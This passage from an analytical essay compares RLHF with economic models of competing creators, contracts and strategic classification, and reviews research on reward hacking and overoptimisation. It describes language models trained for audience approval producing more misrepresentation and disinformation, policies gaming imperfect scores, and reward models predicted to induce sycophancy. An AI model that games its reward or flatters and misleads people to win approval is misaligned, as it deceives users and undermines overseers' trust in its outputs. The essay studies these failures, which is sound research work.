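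A language model also gives different answers to the same prompt, but it does so because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the optimal policy close to the reference model, which spreads its probability over several responses. If the designer lowers the penalty towards zero, the policy settles on the response with the highest score. A creator can't settle on one choice in this way, because a rival who could predict that choice would beat it.

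Rivals don't always have to randomise what they make. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, define an exposure game, in which producers divide a fixed pool of user attention and quality plays no part. They prove that a randomised equilibrium always exists, while one with fixed content exists only in some games. In all these games, a lone producer has nothing to decide. In an exposure game, it gets the whole pool whatever it makes.

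### Specialisation, and the narrowing of a single policy

Rivals can also drive producers into different genres. In the market that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, this depends on the cost of pleasing everybody at once. Take two users whose tastes have nothing in common. A quality of 1 for one of them costs 1. A quality of 1 for both requires a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, which costs $2^{\beta/2}$. If $\beta$ is below 2, that is cheaper than making two separate items, and there is an equilibrium in which all producers make the same compromise. If $\beta$ is above 2, the compromise costs more than two separate items and every symmetric equilibrium has several genres. For two equal groups of users whose tastes are at an angle $\theta$, the general threshold is

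$$\beta^* = \frac{2}{1 - \cos\theta}$$

At 60 degrees the threshold is 4, so producers are less inclined to specialise when users are more alike. The threshold is the same for any number of producers from two upwards. Specialisation also reduces competition. Producers make no profit when there is only one genre, but they can when there are several, like the creators in the last section who aimed at different groups.

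Acharya and colleagues study how paying producers by engagement affects specialisation. In a small version of their model, 60 users care only about cooking and 40 only about chess, and the platform shows each user content on their own subject. If two producers both choose cooking, each gets 30 interested users. Either could get 40 by moving to chess, so one does. Now suppose the platform shows everybody one producer's content on Monday and the other's on Tuesday. A producer then gets 60 interested users with cooking and 40 with chess, whatever the other one does, so both choose cooking. Acharya and colleagues likewise note that when a rule serves producers in turn, each does best with the feature that has the most weight across all users. Payment by score therefore leads to gaming even without a rival, but it leads to specialisation only if producers take users from one another.

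Randomness in the ranking weakens the effect. In an exposure game, the chance of showing a user item $i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$, where $s_i$ is the item's score and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much the platform explores. Hron and colleagues prove that at a high temperature, it is close to an equilibrium for every producer to make content for the average user. They also simulated 10 or 100 producers using MovieLens and LastFM data on people's tastes in films and music. The producers bunched together at the highest temperature tested, 1, but looked for niches and defended them at low temperatures.

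The optimal policy in RLHF has nearly the same formula, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty weight and acts as the temperature. But lowering the temperature makes the policy less varied, whereas it makes creators more varied. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the policy gives the better-scoring answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. On a platform, the exponential divides users among producers, and a sharper division gives a producer more reason to keep serving a small niche. In RLHF, it divides probability among one producer's own answers, so no rival has a reason to keep offering the lower-scoring one.

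The effect of market segmentation doesn't carry over either. A divided audience weakens creators' incentive to invest in quality because they pay the production cost once, however few users they can win. The KL penalty, like the score, is instead an average over prompts. If 1% of prompts are about chess, they get 1% of the weight in both, so the best policy answers them just as it would if every prompt were about chess. In practice, training may still neglect rare prompts because one network has to learn to answer all of them in a limited number of steps, but this isn't an effect of rivalry.

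### Contests inside a training run

Some training methods look like tournaments. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

On average, the subtraction doesn't change what the policy learns. An ordinary policy-gradient method moves the parameters in the direction of $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. Subtracting an amount $b$ that doesn't depend on the response changes this by $b$ times

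$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In a group of $G$ responses, the scores of the other $G - 1$ don't depend on the response in question, so their part of the average drops out. The response's own score makes up $1/G$ of the average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\big] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

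With eight responses, subtracting the average reward makes the average step seven-eighths as long and leaves its direction unchanged. Training subtracts the average to make individual steps less noisy.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two, the better response then always gets $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, whether their scores differ by 0.01 points or 10, so only rank matters. In larger groups, the size of the gaps also matters, but only relative to the spread within the group.

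Even then, the responses all come from one policy and none has a payoff of its own, so they aren't rivals in the way that creators are. If half of them got worse, the rest would look better by comparison, but the policy would gain nothing.

Best-of-$n$ selection rewards responses by rank more explicitly. A developer samples $n$ responses, keeps the one with the highest score, regardless of the margin, and discards the others. With $n = 4$, there is a 68% chance that the winner comes from the top quarter of the model's responses by score. The developer can show the winner to the user or train the model on it. If a first round of training with best-of-4 reproduced the distribution of winners perfectly, a second round would give the same result as best-of-16 from the original model. Further rounds would bring the model closer to producing only its highest-scoring response.

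The contest between a policy's samples reaches the same result as maximising the score directly, whereas the contest between creators never settles on fixed content. Creators who lose have still spent the effort, so at some point they do better to give up. The policy has no such reason to give up, because it loses nothing when a sample is discarded.

Nash learning from human feedback is a real game between two players. It is one of the methods mentioned earlier that train a policy to win comparisons against a second policy. It uses a model of how often people prefer one response to another, rather than a score for each response, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. The second player is often a version of the same policy.

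If preferences come from an underlying score, the game is trivial because the response with the highest score beats every other. It is no longer trivial when preferences form a cycle, which can happen when different people want different things. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. Against the other two answers, A wins 65% of its comparisons on average, C wins 50% and B wins 35%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would therefore rank A first, and RLHF would push the policy towards A. In the game without a penalty, the equilibrium is to give C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, because every answer wins half of its comparisons against this mixture.

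Like the creators' equilibrium, this one is randomised because any fixed choice would lose to some other choice. Of the three results that need rivals, randomisation is the only one that carries over to a form of training. Segmentation and specialisation would also require separate audiences, and the preference model averages everybody into one audience.

### Models trained to win over an audience

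In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to succeed in three markets. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for real candidates or social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people from short character descriptions.

For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, the model wrote two versions and the audience voted between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winners. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience said about the two versions. El and Zou applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then compared each trained model with its untrained original on 1,024 new items. They used GPT-4o to check the results for several kinds of harm.

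These are the results for text feedback. The gain is the share of contests won against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
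| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

The gains also appeared outside the simulation. When El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, the people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

Large percentage increases in harms can come from small rates. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Disinformation in Qwen's posts tripled, the biggest change in the table, but the rate after training was still lower than Llama's before or after training. "Disinformation" here means only numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. For example, one post put the deaths from a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least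 78.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen.

Two results don't fit the idea that models succeed by becoming less honest. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter. When Qwen learned only to imitate winning sales pitches, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate rose by only 0.08 points. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, by an average of 18% and 19%, but disinformation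 in campaign speeches didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou attribute the harms to competition. However, both versions in each training contest came from the same model, and no opponent learned anything in response. This is best-of-2 selection with a vote in place of a score. A monopolist who wanted to please its customers could train its model the same way and would get the same model. I take the experiment as evidence that training for an audience's approval can encourage gaming, at least when the audience can't check the facts. Isolating the effect of competition would require comparing this training with training against rivals that adapt.

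### Models trained to outrank rivals

*RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. Its models play website publishers who want to come first in a search engine's results. In each game, five publishers start with the same short document for a query and revise it over 30 rounds. After each round they learn how the search engine ranked the documents, but not the scores.

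The researchers built two training datasets of the same size. For the static one, the model wrote five variants of a document and the search engine ranked them. For the dynamic one, five copies of the model played the game against one another. In both cases, training then made the model more likely to write documents like the top-ranked one and less likely to write documents like the bottom-ranked one.

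The trained models then played 50 new games against untrained ones. With five players, a win rate of 20% is what chance would give.

| Model and training data | Win rate against different models | Win rate against copies of its untrained self |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral, dynamic | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma, dynamic | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen, dynamic | 33% | 49% |
| Llama, dynamic | 24% | 59% |

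The last column makes the trained models look stronger than they are, because identical opponents split their wins among themselves. But Mistral won 72% to 74% of the rounds in one-on-one games against its untrained version. Llama only tied with the best untrained opponent when it faced different models.

Mordo and colleagues conclude from the gap between 29% and 60% that a publisher has to learn how to play against opponents who adapt, as well as what the search engine ranks highly. That's a reasonable interpretation, but some of the improvement may come from practice at using past rankings. The dynamic data came from rounds with a history of earlier rankings, which the model would also see in the real games, while the prompt for writing the static variants included none. The opponents in the training games were also untrained copies, so they adapted only by reading the rankings.

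In most rounds, the trained Mistral's documents were more faithful to the original than those of its untrained opponents, so it didn't win by being less faithful. In a separate test on documents from a student competition, training for rank raised the model's faithfulness score from 0.35 to 0.41. The students, who were also trying to win, scored 0.79.

These games also give some evidence on narrowing. Competing documents were more alike when the trained model had learned from rankings of its own variants than when it had learned from contests, which fits the contrast between a single policy and a field of rivals. But documents became more similar over time in every setting, and adding more trained models generally increased the similarity, so rivalry alone evidently doesn't produce specialisation. Each game had only one query and one search engine. This resembles the case in Jagadeesan and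 colleagues' market where users have identical tastes and all producers make the same genre. A policy trained on one reward model has neither rivals nor a variety of evaluators.

### When competition between providers protects users

Whether rivalry is bad for users depends on who picks the winner. In the worked case with two creators, the platform picked by engagement and the user's utility was 0. If the user instead picked the item with the higher utility, $q - g + 1$, gaming would lower a creator's chance of winning. The outcome would then be the same as under quality ranking, with an average utility of 5/3, which is higher than the 1 the user gets from a lone creator paid by rank.

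Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a similar result for companies that provide AI models. Each company commits to rules for how its model converses. The user knows these rules, talks to the models and then takes an action. No single company's utility has to match the user's. The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's utility for every action and state of the world.

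Their example is a doctor who consults models made by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each cares about the patient's health but also values a prescription of its own drug at $+0.3$ and of its competitor's at $-0.3$. Both models are biased, but the biases cancel, so the average of the two utilities is exactly the patient's health.

Theorem 1 states that in any Nash equilibrium, the user then does at least as well as with a single perfectly aligned model, minus $2\varepsilon$. The argument is short:

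1. Suppose one company switched to the conversation rule that is best for the user. The user could ignore the other models, so she would do at least as well as with an aligned model.
2. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching, so each company's utility is already at least as high as it would be after the switch.
3. The same must then be true of the weighted average of their utilities.
4. This average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own utility (plus a constant), both before and after the switch. So the user must already be doing about as well as she would after it.

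The third step requires the switch to have the same outcome whichever company makes it. This requirement is met if the best rule would let the user learn which action is best for her, because she would then take that action whoever told her about it. In another version of the game, where the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, the result holds without this requirement.

The condition fails when the companies share a bias. Suppose every company gains an extra 0.2 whenever the user chooses an action that keeps her on the product for longer. Every weighted average of the companies' utilities then contains the same 0.2. The constant can offset half of it, which leaves $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the theorem's bound on the user's loss is 0.2, the same size as the bias. Adding a hundred more companies with the same bias wouldn't lower that bound. According to Collina and colleagues,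 meeting the condition also isn't enough if the companies don't compete.

One test of the condition used a language model in place of a human to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, along with up to 100 imperfect copies made by rewording the model's instructions. The best mixture of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy. Rewording is a favourable case, though, because it tends to produce errors in different directions. In a harder test using opinion polls, a mixture of language models also came closer to people's answers than any individual model on a wide range of questions.

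The theory also assumes an unusually well-informed user, who knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. The simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* saw two sales pitches and couldn't check either against the product description. If real users choose a chatbot the way those shoppers chose a product, providers will compete on how good their answers look. If the people who compare responses for different companies all tend to prefer flattering ones, the companies' models will share that bias, so it won't cancel out across them.

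## One producer and one evaluator: effort, cost and overoptimisation

Ordinary RLHF has no rival producers, but economists have also studied single workers whose performance is measured imperfectly. Their work helps explain why a single policy games its score. It doesn't explain why a policy's answers often get better before they get worse, because a policy expends no effort in producing them.

### Paying for what can be measured

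*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that standardized tests cover.

In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and an employer sees noisy measurements of some of them. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. When tasks compete for the agent's time, a bonus for one discourages work on the others, because time spent on them doesn't earn that bonus. The employer can't pay a bonus for a task it can't measure, so it can encourage that task only by cutting the bonus for the others.

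Their Proposition 1 gives an extreme case of this. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and the contractor cares only about the total time spent. The best contract of this form then pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Any bonus for punctuality would make an hour spent on punctuality worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor would spend no time on detail. A fixed wage works under the model's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

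The reference model is the closest thing in RLHF to a contractor on a fixed wage, because it gives decent answers without any reward. Taken literally, the proposition implies that developers should keep the reference model whenever the reward model misses something essential. But the proposition assumes that even the smallest bonus draws all of the contractor's time to one task, whereas a small reward under a KL penalty moves the policy only a small distance.

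### Inducing effort instead of gaming

Computer scientists developed a related theory for classifiers. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to choose students, parents could fill their attics with unread books.

Their model is a Stackelberg game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant then changes the input, at a cost, to get accepted. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant will make any change needed for acceptance that costs less than 2. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. Parents will then buy up to 99 books to get their child accepted. If the school requires 150, exactly the homes that started with more than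 50 will reach the threshold. The classifier is then perfectly accurate, but many parents have spent money on books only to reach the threshold.

This is a poor match for RLHF because Jury wants to know what the input was before Contestant changed it. A developer doesn't need to work out what the reference model would have answered, because training is meant to change the answers, and some of the changes are improvements.

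*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) allows for both. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among actions, the actions raise observable features, and the evaluator scores the features without seeing the actions. In the paper's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both the test score and the homework score, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the test score alone and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework score alone.

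The shortcut raises the mark on either piece of work more than studying does. But suppose that marks rise in proportion to effort, and the teacher gives the test a weight of $w$ and the homework a weight of $1-w$. A unit of studying then adds 2 to the grade, while a unit of cheating adds $3w$ and a unit of copying adds $3(1-w)$. If $w$ is between one-third and two-thirds, the student does best by putting all their effort into studying. If studying added just 1 to each piece of work, no weights would make it the best choice, since one of the shortcuts would always add at least 1.5.

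A scoring rule is reasonable if higher features never lower the score. In general, no reasonable rule can induce an action if the agent can replace it with a mix of other actions that takes less effort and keeps every feature at least as high. If no such mix exists, some reasonable rule can induce the action. Theorem 3 adds that a weighted sum of the features is then enough, so more complicated formulas can't induce any additional actions.

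Two measures help in the classroom because studying improves both, while each shortcut improves only one. If a website raised the test and homework scores by 3 each per unit of effort, it would be a better use of the student's effort than studying, however the two scores were weighted. An evaluator who adds a second measure therefore needs to check that the existing shortcut doesn't also raise the new measure.

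*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a later extension of this model to several rounds, in which real improvements last from one round to the next but gaming has to start again. This lets the evaluator induce more kinds of good behaviour. A student who has learned algebra still knows it next term, but one who copied homework has to copy again for the next assignment. Training gives a policy no such asymmetry, because an update that teaches it to flatter lasts as long as one that teaches it algebra. More recently, Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studied how to classify people accurately when they can both game and improve. There too, the producers are people who start with different abilities, and the evaluator has to tell them apart.

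### Reward hacking as one agent's optimum

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model directly to AI systems. They argue that reward hacking, a common name for gaming by AI systems, is inevitable under any realistic evaluation. Their argument has five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
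3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. When an agent has several tools, some pairs of tools add quality dimensions of their own, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other.

The designer gives each dimension $i$ a true weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if it had its own effective weights:

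$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The agent has partly absorbed the designer's goals. The alignment gap $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, represents how far the evaluation, rather than those goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

By Proposition 1, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions, and the designer gets less value than from an agent with the true weights. The proof uses the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$, which is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. The agent therefore moves effort away from the unmeasured dimensions. Only one division of effort is best for the designer, so any other gives the designer less value.

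Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, but one is unmeasured. The output in each is the square root of the effort, total effort is 1, and all true and reward weights equal 1. An even split of effort is best and gives a value of $2\sqrt{0.5} = 1.414$. With an alignment gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for the measured dimension and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. For square-root outputs, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so the agent puts 0.8 into the measured dimension and 0.2 into the other. This lowers the value to $\sqrt{0.8} + \sqrt{0.2} = 1.342$.

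| Alignment gap | Effort on the unmeasured dimension | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.414 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.342 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.095 | 22.6% |

So "inevitable" distortion can be very small. With a gap of 0.5, effort on the unmeasured dimension falls by more than half, but the designer loses only about 5% of the value.

The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is also Wang and Huang's distortion index, which they propose calculating before deployment to predict which dimensions an agent will overdo. For example, if human raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, the reward model will give too much weight to satisfaction, and the index will predict sycophancy.

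This is a useful idea, but their rule for reading the index is wrong. Under their Corollary 1, a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. But if the reward weight in the example above were 0.9 instead of 1, the measured dimension would have an index of 0.95 and get 78% of the effort, when the best share is 50%. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

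The word "equilibrium" adds little here because the model has only one agent, and Garrido-Merchán proved that a single agent's equilibrium is just an optimum.

The proposition also assumes much of its conclusion. Distortion follows because the alignment gap is above zero and unmeasured dimensions get no reward. But an evaluation with few outputs can still reflect many dimensions. Suppose a reward model outputs the single number $q_1 + q_2$. It has one output for two quality dimensions, so it satisfies the second axiom, but an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score allows optimisation in only one direction. That is true, but the designer's objective is also a single number, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The problem with real reward models is that their outputs depend on quality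 in the wrong way, and producing a single number doesn't cause that.

It is also unclear how to measure the gap. Wang and Huang suggest comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a policy that had learned to flatter everyone all the time would behave the same in both conditions, so its measured gap would be zero.

The fifth axiom supports a further claim, that hacking gets worse without limit as agents get more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create 55 quality dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. But the loss can shrink as coverage falls. Extending the worked example to many equal dimensions, with the gap still at 0.5, gives a loss of 1.1% with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. When the evaluation measures almost none of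 the dimensions, the agent has little to divert its effort towards and mostly follows the designer's goals. The loss would keep growing only if the reward weights on the measured dimensions rose as coverage fell.

The model's most important limitation for RLHF is that none of its dimensions is harmful. Effort spent on the wrong dimension is partly wasted but still produces some value, and an agent with a larger budget always produces more. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent might degrade the evaluation itself, so that greater capability would make things worse, but they don't have a complete proof. Their proved results contain no counterpart to overoptimisation, where further training makes the answers worse.

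### What a policy pays instead of effort

Instead of effort, a policy pays the KL penalty. The best policy under that penalty, $\pi^*$, appeared earlier without a proof, which takes only a few lines. For a given prompt, it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$. Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

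$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

A worker with a limited budget of effort neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure, but under this cost the optimal policy changes how common an unmeasured feature is only if the feature is correlated with the score. Suppose that the use of metric units has no effect on the score and is independent of everything that does. The exponential factor then multiplies the probabilities of metric and non-metric responses equally, so metric units stay exactly as common as they were.

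When the score and another feature $u$ follow a joint normal distribution under the reference model, the change in the feature's average is

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}(u, r)}{\beta}$$

An unmeasured feature therefore improves if it usually accompanies high scores and gets worse if it usually accompanies low ones. Answers might become less concise, for example, because a reward model that favours thorough answers will tend to give short ones low scores.

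In the classroom example, a scoring rule that stops the student from cheating would still make a trained policy use both shortcuts more, though each would increase less than studying. With equal weights, the grade is $2q + 1.5g_1 + 1.5g_2$, where $q$ is studying and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two shortcuts, and the student puts all of the available effort into studying. If a policy is trained on this score and the three features are independent standard normal variables under its reference model, the same formula shows that training raises the average of $q$ by $2/\beta$ and the average of each shortcut by $1.5/\beta$.

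### A case in which utility rises and then falls

A small example with one harmful feature is enough to produce overoptimisation. Suppose that quality $q$ and gaming $g$ vary independently across the reference model's responses, each with a standard normal distribution. The score is $q + g$, but the true utility is

$$q - 0.25\,g^2$$

Here $g$ could be the length of a response compared with the ideal. Lengthening a very short answer improves it, but once the answer is long enough, each addition does more harm than the one before.

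The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by $e^{(q+g)/\beta}$. For a standard normal variable, this moves the average from 0 to $1/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is $1/(2\beta^2)$ for each of the two features, or $1/\beta^2$ in total. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, both averages are equal to $d$. The gains over the reference model are therefore

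$$\text{score: } 2d \qquad\qquad \text{true utility: } d - 0.25\,d^2$$

| KL divergence (nats) | Penalty weight $\beta$ | Gain in score | Gain in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 10 | −1.25 |

True utility peaks at 4 nats. By 16 nats the policy is no better than the reference model, although its score has kept rising.

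In this example, gaming and quality raise the score equally and incur the same penalty. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require the third of the four premises set out earlier, that the features users dislike incur a smaller penalty than quality. It happens here because the benefit of quality grows in proportion to $d$ while the harm from gaming grows in proportion to $d^2$.

Different assumptions about harm produce different curves. If true utility were $q - 0.25g$, the gain would be $0.75d$, and more training would always help. If it were $q - 2g$, the gain would be $-d$, and training would do harm from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also makes the point that an imperfect score doesn't guarantee a rise followed by a fall. In its simplest counterexample, the score is too high by the same amount for every response, so it still ranks them all correctly,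 and choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

### What the measurements show

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement of the overoptimisation curve. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

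They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection by proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. The gold score followed these formulas, in which $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy:

$$\text{best-of-}n\text{: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

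The answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", show what the decline can look like. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which is correct. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a negative gold score. But individual questions don't follow the average curve closely. Among 30,000 answers to the same riddle, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

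The best-of-$n$ formula has the same form as the utility gain in the worked example, where $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25. Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients similarly. In their account, $a$ is lower because some of the optimisation selects harmless noise in the proxy. In the worked example, half of the gain in score comes from $g$, so even without harm, utility would rise only half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so $b$, to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may give long answers high scores however long they are.

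The formula for reinforcement learning is different, even though the worked example describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This is probably because actual training also changes the policy in ways that add KL divergence without affecting the score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ loses all its gains at 4 times the KL divergence at which they peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

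Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. The KL penalty had no measurable effect on the gold score at a given distance from the reference model, so it worked like stopping training early. This fits the worked example, where changing $\beta$ moves the policy along the curve but doesn't alter the mix of quality and gaming. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to training settings.

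Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons. These methods rearrange the formula for the optimal policy and treat $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. The researchers trained models with between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and its implicit score depended more on summary length than those of the larger models.

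In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias report a larger experiment on how much human data it takes to delay the peak. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

Their theory treats gold scores as normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a policy's KL divergence is at most $K$ and its training data contains $M$ comparisons, its average gain can't be more than

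$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ also applies to the worked example. The score there has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is $2d$, which is exactly what the optimal policy gains. If the policy could optimise quality directly, it would gain $1.41d$ in quality instead of $d$.

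The part with $M$ implies that extra data soon brings diminishing returns. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that limit by only 37%. In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, though for the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The results clearly rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

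The bound limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't imply that utility will eventually fall. In the proof that a policy can come close to the bound, the proxy score of each response is its expected gold score given the comparisons. Choosing responses with higher scores on such a proxy can't lower the expected gold score, however far the policy moves. Limited data alone can therefore cause a plateau, but a decline requires a proxy that systematically overestimates the gold scores of some of the responses it ranks highest.

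Recent training often replaces the single reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks answers against. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they graded it on a separate benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini, as the gold judge. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions the gold judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

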